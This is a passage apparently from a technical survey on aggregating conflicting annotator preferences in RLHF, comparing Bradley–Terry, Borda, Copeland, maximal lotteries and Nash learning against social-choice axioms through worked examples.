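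The training method has to track which answers came from the same annotator, because pooling the answers discards the extra information. The lower bound D still applies to Borda's rule and maximal lotteries no matter how many comparisons each annotator makes. Shirali and colleagues use paired answers from the same person to approximately correct DPO. They also show that when every type of user labels every pair, a loss that skips the reward model can find the best policy by discarding all pairs on which the types disagree. They prove that no such loss can use those pairs. Training a separate reward model for each type makes use of them but takes more computation and storage.

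#### Best-of-three choices

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study a model in which utilities follow a joint normal distribution, so a person who likes one response may be more likely to like another. They prove that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal these correlations. For instance, if all responses have the same average utility, each response in a pair is preferred half the time, whatever the correlations are.

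Best-of-three choices can reveal correlations between utilities. If the utilities of three such responses are independent and equally variable, annotators choose each response a third of the time. If two of the responses are near-copies, those two share half of the choices and the third gets the other half. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine the averages and correlations of all the utilities, except for a common scale and any amount that a person adds equally to all their utilities.

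That helps a developer predict what else a person will like, but it would not solve the Pell Grant problem. In a joint normal distribution, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so the model cannot represent a majority with a mild preference opposed by a minority with a strong one.

#### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover average utility from anonymous annotators who each make only one choice. It relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of decisions, in which a person's evidence drifts randomly at an average rate v, the difference in utility between the two responses. The person chooses when the evidence reaches +b or −b. The chance of choosing the first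 response is σ(2bv), so the model reduces to Bradley–Terry when response times are ignored.

In the population with a strong minority for X, the model implies that the minority would decide in about half the average time of the others. Votes for X would therefore tend to be faster than votes for Y, which reveals which side cares more. The method has two steps:

1. Estimate b from the fastest responses, whose timing depends mostly on b.
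2. Count each choice as positive or negative, multiply it by a weight that depends on its response time, and average the results. For fast responses, the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, where t is the time.

The average converges to the true average utility difference for any population whose differences have a limit. The method did as well as a version given b in advance, both on simulated data and on a dataset of people's choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later. The error of estimates from choices alone stopped falling at a fixed level.

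The main theory assumes that everyone has the same b. If some people are more cautious, their slow answers will look like weak preferences. When people compare long responses, their response times also include reading time, which Echenique and colleagues adjust for. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, although collecting them would be easy.

#### Stated strength and agreement

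*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption about response times, comparing them only within a group, such as one annotator's answers, and using only their order. The method sorts the group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and treats this list as a ranking. Each comparison's score is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, and an extra item with a score of zero goes at the bottom. Fitting a Plackett–Luce model to the list then favors larger reward gaps for faster choices. With only one comparison in the list, the method is identical to Bradley–Terry. The method can also sort by any other sign of preference strength.

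In simulations, the method needed only 61 to 83 percent of the data to match Bradley–Terry. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. They tested the resulting reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

| Sign of strength | Result compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
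| Annotator's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points higher, within chance |
| Response time | No improvement |

The annotators also had to explain their choices and rate several qualities, which may have hidden any link between response time and strength of preference. When the method used agreement as the sign of strength, it matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs.

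Agreement is the most successful signal but the least suited to measuring average benefit, because it shows how many people share a preference, not how much it matters to each of them. In the Pell Grant example, most groups of four students would largely agree that the response should leave the grant out. A method that treats agreement as strength of preference would tend to widen the reward gap in favor of leaving it out.

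## Majority rules, lotteries and the choice of axioms

Three of the five annotators prefer the biting joke, A, to both the mild joke, B, and the polite refusal, C, but Borda's rule and Bradley–Terry rank B first. A developer who thinks the majority should decide can take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, or skip the reward model and train the language model to produce responses that win majority votes.

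### Voting on each pair first

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small change to standard reward modeling. When several annotators compare the same pair of responses, the developer replaces their votes with one label for the response most of them preferred, then fits Bradley–Terry as usual.

With majority labels, Bradley–Terry still orders responses by their total vote shares, as in the proof that it agrees with Borda's rule. But each share is now either 1 or 0, so a response's total is the number of majority contests it wins, and the fitted model ranks responses by the Copeland rule.

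| Response | Total of vote shares | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2 |
| B | 1.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 |

The fit now returns A, B, C. It always puts a Condorcet winner first, and it returns the majority ranking whenever there is one.

Majority labels discard the size of each majority. A's 3–2 win over B counts as much as B's 5–0 win over C, so the fit puts B halfway between the other two. C never wins a contest, so the likelihood has no finite maximum, and the size of the gaps depends on how the developer regularizes the rewards, not on the votes. If the developer subtracts λ/2 times the sum of squared rewards from the log-likelihood, A leads B by 1.8 when λ is 0.1 and by 3.4 when λ is 0.01.

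#### A majority of one

Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite failing so many axioms. Developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, so every vote share is already 1 or 0, and ordinary Bradley–Terry follows the Copeland rule for those labels.

One person's answer may not match the majority's, which weakens this defense. Suppose a randomly chosen member of the joke panel judges each pair, with a separate draw for each. A wins both of its contests 36 percent of the time, B wins both of its contests 40 percent of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24 percent. The fit therefore puts B first more often than A, the Condorcet winner. If a reward model treats many prompts as alike, it also averages their single labels, which restores the vote shares and Borda's order.

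Finding the real majority takes many labels when opinion is divided. If 60 percent of a large population prefers one response, a panel of five random people has a 68 percent chance of voting for it, and a panel of about 65 has a 95 percent chance. For a 51–49 split, a 95 percent chance requires nearly 7,000 people. Few datasets have close to that many labels per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset with more than most, in which at least 10 people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. With ten people and a 60–40 split, the vote favors the less popular response 17 percent of the time and ties 20 percent of the time.

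### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. Let M(x, y) be the number of annotators who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A distribution p is a maximal lottery if, for every response y,

sum over responses x of p(x) × M(x, y) ≥ 0.

For the jokes, the lottery always selects A. A has a margin of +1 against both B and C, so any distribution that sometimes selects B or C loses to A on average. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it all the probability.

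If one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, the majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2–1. The maximal lottery then gives each response a probability of one third. Against A, for example, C wins by one vote and B loses by one vote, so they contribute +1/3 and −1/3 to the lottery's average margin, which is therefore zero.

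When the margins in a three-way cycle differ, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 3 votes, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1, so the probabilities of A, B and C are 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. If C beat A by more votes, B's probability would rise and C's would fall. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that maximal lotteries are not monotonic, meaning that a response can lose probability after annotators move it up.

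#### Training a model to win comparisons

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, trains a language model toward such a lottery. A preference model takes two responses and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. Two copies of the language model play a game that a copy wins by producing the response people would prefer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither copy can do better by changing its behavior. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

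That result ignores the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. With the penalty, the equilibrium has the same form as in standard RLHF, but a response's reward is its chance of beating the model's own current responses:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β × chance that y beats a response from π).

If the starting model gives the three jokes equal probability, the equilibrium depends on β as follows.

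| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| 10 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |

B narrowly leads under weak training because the opposing copy still refuses 27 percent of the time, and B beats a refusal more reliably than A does. A takes the lead once refusals fall below a fifth, at β above about 2.3. A developer who adopts Nash learning to respect the majority therefore needs fairly strong training to get that result.

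### How often majorities form a cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that a reward function can match every majority preference if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. In their simulation, about 6 percent of the ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produced a cycle. They also prove that with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, even if the annotators follow a Plackett–Luce model with unequal weights.

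The theorem mostly reflects the small size of the panel. Under one Plackett–Luce model, a response with a higher weight beats every response with a lower weight in a large enough population, so the population's majorities cannot form a cycle. But a few annotators judging many responses will produce a cycle by chance. A cycle among weaker responses also does little harm if there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats all the others. As the number of responses grows, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls much more slowly than the chance of avoiding a cycle. With three annotators, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

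Real votes usually have a Condorcet winner when there are only a few options. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found one in 99.6 percent of US ranked-choice elections, 98.7 percent of Scottish ones and 73.6 percent of 22,309 internet polls. The share depends heavily on the kind of question. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86 percent of the elections had a Condorcet winner, but only 37 percent of the rankings of cities did. In another 28 percent of the city rankings, some option lost no pairwise contest but tied at least one.

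#### Evidence from language models

Votes on language models depart slightly from a single scale. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero. In the three-way cycle above, each is ln 2, so the total is 2.08. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, measured this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, the site behind the LMArena leaderboard. The cyclic part made up 4.2 percent of the variation in log odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent from chance alone. After correcting for noise, Xing estimated that a single scale loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison.

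*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a larger study of 1.8 million Arena votes, found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts using a single scale. This is apparently because people comparing such similar models focus on the few details that differ. A correction with four to six parameters roughly halved the error in these odds but barely changed the leaderboard order.

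Arena users may also be unusually inconsistent. *Inclusion Arena* (2025), which describes a platform that collects votes inside working apps, reports that its data fit a single scale better than Chatbot Arena's.

Other kinds of cycle are weaker evidence of disagreement between people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles within the preferences of individual model judges comparing long answers, in 4.7 percent of tests for GPT-4o and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy and speed as voters, and found at least one cycle among language models in 51 of 57 test subjects. It searched every set of three measures and three models, so a single cycle was easy to find. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built cycles on purpose by letting a different criterion decide each pair, which is a good way to test whether a method can learn a cycle but doesn't show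 how common cycles are.

None of these studies measures how often majority cycles occur when many people rank the same responses to one prompt, which is what a developer would need to know. The available evidence suggests that cycles are a minor problem for short lists and a more serious one for long lists of similar responses.

#### The cost of giving up a shared scale

A method that represents cycles must learn the result of each pair separately. Nine responses have 36 pairs but only eight independent reward gaps. Estimating each pair from its own votes therefore takes 4.5 times as many comparisons as fitting a single reward scale to the same precision, if that scale is correct, the responses are evenly matched, and every pair is compared equally often. With n responses, the factor is n/2. A neural preference model needs fewer comparisons because it generalizes from similar pairs, but its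 predictions depend on how well it generalizes.

More data helps only if the model can represent the true preferences. Xing's estimate suggests that a single scale misses very little on average, at least for whole language models. A developer with few labels will therefore often do better with Bradley–Terry, even if its assumptions are slightly wrong. This argument is weaker when a question is closely divided, because a small error can change the winner.

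### The axioms side by side

The table assumes complete rankings and an unrestricted score for each response, because a restricted reward function can violate even unanimity. The clone column uses Tideman's test.

| Method | Unanimity | Condorcet winner first | Reinforcement | Clones | Arrow's independence | Strategyproofness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Ties possible | No | Yes | No | No | No |
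| Borda and Bradley–Terry | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Plackett–Luce | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | Weaker form | No |

Plurality can tie a response with one that everyone considers worse, when no one ranks either first. Xiao and colleagues' proof for Copeland shows only that the unanimously preferred response has at least as many wins as the other, but it must have more, because it also beats the other head to head. Plackett–Luce satisfies unanimity because, if the preferred response had the lower weight, swapping the two weights would raise the likelihood. For maximal lotteries, unanimity means never selecting a response that everyone ranks below some other response.

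Plackett–Luce fails reinforcement in a small example. If five annotators rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A, the fit puts A first. Nine more annotators, split equally among A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, produce a three-way tie when fitted alone. Reinforcement requires A to stay first when the two groups merge, but the merged fit puts B first.

Maximal lotteries satisfy part of reinforcement because margins add up when groups merge. A lottery that is unbeaten in both groups stays unbeaten in the merged group, but other lotteries may become unbeaten too. For example, if one group has a three-way cycle and another has the same cycle in reverse, the only maximal lottery for each group gives the three alternatives equal probabilities. Merging the groups cancels every margin, so every lottery is maximal.

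Copeland fails the clone test when majorities form a cycle. In the three-way cycle, A, B and C each win one contest. If we add a slightly worse copy of B that every annotator ranks directly below B, A and B each win two contests and C drops out of the tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries pass the test.

They also credit maximal lotteries with a probabilistic form of independence. Arrow's original condition still fails when applied to the probabilities of two responses. In the seven-annotator cycle, A and C each have probability 3/7. If every annotator moves B to the bottom, C beats both rivals and gets all the probability, although nobody has changed the order of A and C. A weaker property does hold: removing a response that the lottery never selects leaves the lottery unbeaten.

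The last column doesn't show that some rules are easier to manipulate than others. In the joke example, nobody can gain under Copeland or a maximal lottery, because three of the five annotators rank A first. But the burying that worked against the Mallows model also works against a maximal lottery. In that example, two annotators rank A, B, C, four rank B, A, C and three rank C, A, B. A wins with certainty if everyone is honest. If the four who prefer B bury A below C, the lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/3, 5/9 and 1/9. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) finds that groups can manipulate related rules at very similar rates, and it places Copeland in a family with Black's and Slater's rules.

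### What people want the axioms to protect

Some researchers see aggregation mainly as a measurement problem, in which all the annotators are trying to identify the same quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, treats most cycles as near ties or conflicting labels. It corrects those labels or gives them less weight, then uses Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation. On this view, violating an axiom on a rare profile matters less than a large estimation error on ordinary data.

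Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue instead that a model should reflect what most people want. They consider the Condorcet winner the best available consensus and treat a lack of consensus as a reason to vary the model's answers.

Defenders of Borda's rule think a consensus should take account of the minority's preferences as well as the majority's, and two of the five annotators rank A last. They can also appeal to the reinforcement axiom and to Maskin's argument about the intensity of preferences.

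Kim and colleagues object that RLHF without a penalty lets a tiny lead in votes decide everything, and the same objection applies to Nash learning. Their axiom of population-proportional alignment requires each response's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Random dictatorship, which follows one annotator chosen at random, matches these shares exactly. If 60 percent of annotators rank A first and 40 percent rank B first, it would give A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent.

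In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) rejects the shared target itself. If 60 percent of users like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, a model can give each group what it wants. Gârbacea uses Arrow's theorem only as motivation, because its formal conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF, and takes from it that no way of merging different preferences is neutral about values. Gârbacea proposes keeping shared safety limits and personalizing everything else.

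### Questions with a correct answer

Proportional methods do badly on factual questions. If 40 percent of annotators believe a false answer, a proportional model gives that answer 40 percent of the time. Personalization could be worse, since it might confirm each user's mistakes. Compromise has no special value either, because an answer nobody objects to can still be wrong.

The case for measurement is strongest here, but it does not always favor Bradley–Terry. In Xing's example, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C, but annotators notice some differences more easily than others. In one version, about 60 percent choose A over B, 60 percent choose A over C, and 88 percent choose B over C. Every majority is right, but Bradley–Terry puts B first. The pattern is nearly the same as in the joke example, except that there is now a correct answer. If C contains an obvious error and B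 a subtle one, the easy comparison between B and C can outweigh the harder comparison between A and B.

Majority labels would fix that example. They would not help if most annotators missed the subtle error or preferred B for its confident tone. Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate quality from attention and bias. In Xing's model, if annotators are half as attentive, settling a close comparison takes about four times as many labels. Giving annotators more time, sources or automatic checks may therefore help more than changing the voting rule.

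### Questions of taste

If only one person will read a joke and the system knows that person's taste, personalization is the natural choice. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks. But a new user has no history, and past answers may be poor evidence of taste. Ghafouri and colleagues found that typical annotators were routinely inconsistent across similar prompts, so a personalized system could treat passing reactions as settled preferences.

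Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that reduces guesswork by offering k responses and letting the user choose. They prove that the highest win rate such a model can guarantee against any model that offers one response is k/(k + 1), which is two thirds with two responses and three quarters with three. A model can reach this rate by drawing k independent samples from one suitable distribution.

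Nash learning without a penalty would offer A every time, so it does not provide that distribution for the jokes. Cai and Zheng's method has the model compete against k copies of itself at once. With k = 2, and with ties between identical jokes split evenly, the equilibrium is to tell A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. Occasionally offering B helps the model win because two annotators like B best and the other copies rarely offer it.

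If the model can show only one joke to everyone, the developer still has to choose between the majority's favorite and the compromise selected by the Borda count. Treating the minority's answers as noise is hardest to defend here, because those answers may accurately describe the minority's taste.

### Contested values

On a political question, a developer may not want the model to take the side that 51 percent of annotators support. Borda's rule can favor a balanced answer that few people rank first and few rank last. However, the candidates must include such an answer, and adding near-copies of a candidate can change the result. A proportional model gives different sides to different users at random, so it represents the population over many conversations, but each person still gets only one side. Personalization gives people the side they already favor, and Gârbacea acknowledges the risks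 of filter bubbles, entrenched values and manipulation.

Randomness is dangerous when a response can harm someone else. Suppose 60 percent of annotators want the model to refuse a risky request and 40 percent want it to help. A proportional model helps 40 percent of the time, so a user who asks five times has a 92 percent chance of getting help. Majority rule refuses every time, but even majority rule may be the wrong standard if the people at risk are not among the annotators. Gârbacea's shared safety limits address the problem by excluding such requests from personalization, but someone still has to decide where the limits lie, which raises the same aggregation problem for the questions with the highest stakes.

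### Axioms for a model's behavior

A language model gives responses with various probabilities, so ordering the rewards correctly does not guarantee that the trained model gives the preferred response more often. Bradley–Terry satisfies unanimity by giving B, the mild joke, a reward 1.55 higher than that of C, the refusal. At a β of 1, training multiplies the odds of B against C by 4.7. If the starting model refuses more than 4.7 times as often as it tells the joke, the trained model still refuses more often, although every annotator prefers the joke. Unanimity remains a sensible requirement, but a developer has to apply it to the model's probabilities as well as to the rewards.

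The Condorcet requirement is more controversial for a model than for a ranking, where it means putting A first. The strictest version would require the model to give A every time, which no proportional method can do, because two of the five annotators rank B first. A milder version would make the Condorcet winner the most likely response, but that can conflict with proportionality too. If two annotators rank A > B > C, two rank C > B > A and one ranks B > C > A, then B beats both rivals but has only a fifth of the first places, while A and C have two fifths each.

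Xiao and colleagues propose axioms designed for probabilities. One of them, preference matching, requires the model to reproduce the vote shares whenever one set of probabilities can fit all of them. With only jokes A and B to choose from, the model should tell A 60 percent of the time. Bradley–Terry rewards achieve this at a β of 1 if the starting model tells both jokes equally often. At a β of 10, the same rewards make the model tell A 98 percent of the time. Meeting the axiom therefore depends on the training penalty as much as on the voting rule.

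Their strongest axiom, group preference matching, divides annotators into groups that each have preferences fitting a single scale, then averages the groups' probabilities. For the jokes, the target is 60 percent A, 40 percent B and no refusals, which random dictatorship also gives. Standard Bradley–Terry rewards, with a β of 1 and a uniform starting policy, give 38 percent A, 51 percent B and 11 percent refusals.

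Pairwise votes do not always contain enough information to find such a target. If one annotator ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, every contest is tied, and A and C each have half of the first places. Every contest is also tied if the rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B, but then B and C share the first places. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-place shares are consistent with the votes. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so its share of first places cannot exceed its lowest vote share against any rival. For the jokes, these limits are 60, 40 and 0 percent. They add up to 100 percent, so the actual shares must equal them.

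*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward functions whose weighted votes match the share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair. In the jokes example, a 60 percent weight on the ranking A, B, C and a 40 percent weight on B, C, A matches those shares exactly. If an exact solution exists for m responses, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings are enough, but deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

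A cycle is easier to handle when the output is a set of probabilities. Xiao and colleagues' axiom of preference equivalence requires equal probabilities for responses in symmetric positions, such as the three in the simple cycle. Exact Bradley–Terry rewards are equal for these three, so RLHF satisfies the axiom here if the starting model gives them equal probabilities. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that training noise can break the tie in practice, and strong training then magnifies the difference.

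Arrow's independence axiom needs the most rethinking. Random dictatorship never selects C while B is available, but selects it 40 percent of the time once B is removed. Requiring the odds of A against C to stay fixed would mean ignoring the two people who lost their favorite.

An and Du suggest using axioms both to specify a system and to audit it after training. They warn that requiring guarantees to hold for every possible profile can rule out methods that work well on realistic data, while guarantees that hold only under certain conditions can fail when the data or people's incentives change. An audit would sample the trained model's responses to prompts for which several people have ranked the available responses, then count how often the model gives a response that all of them ranked below another available one.
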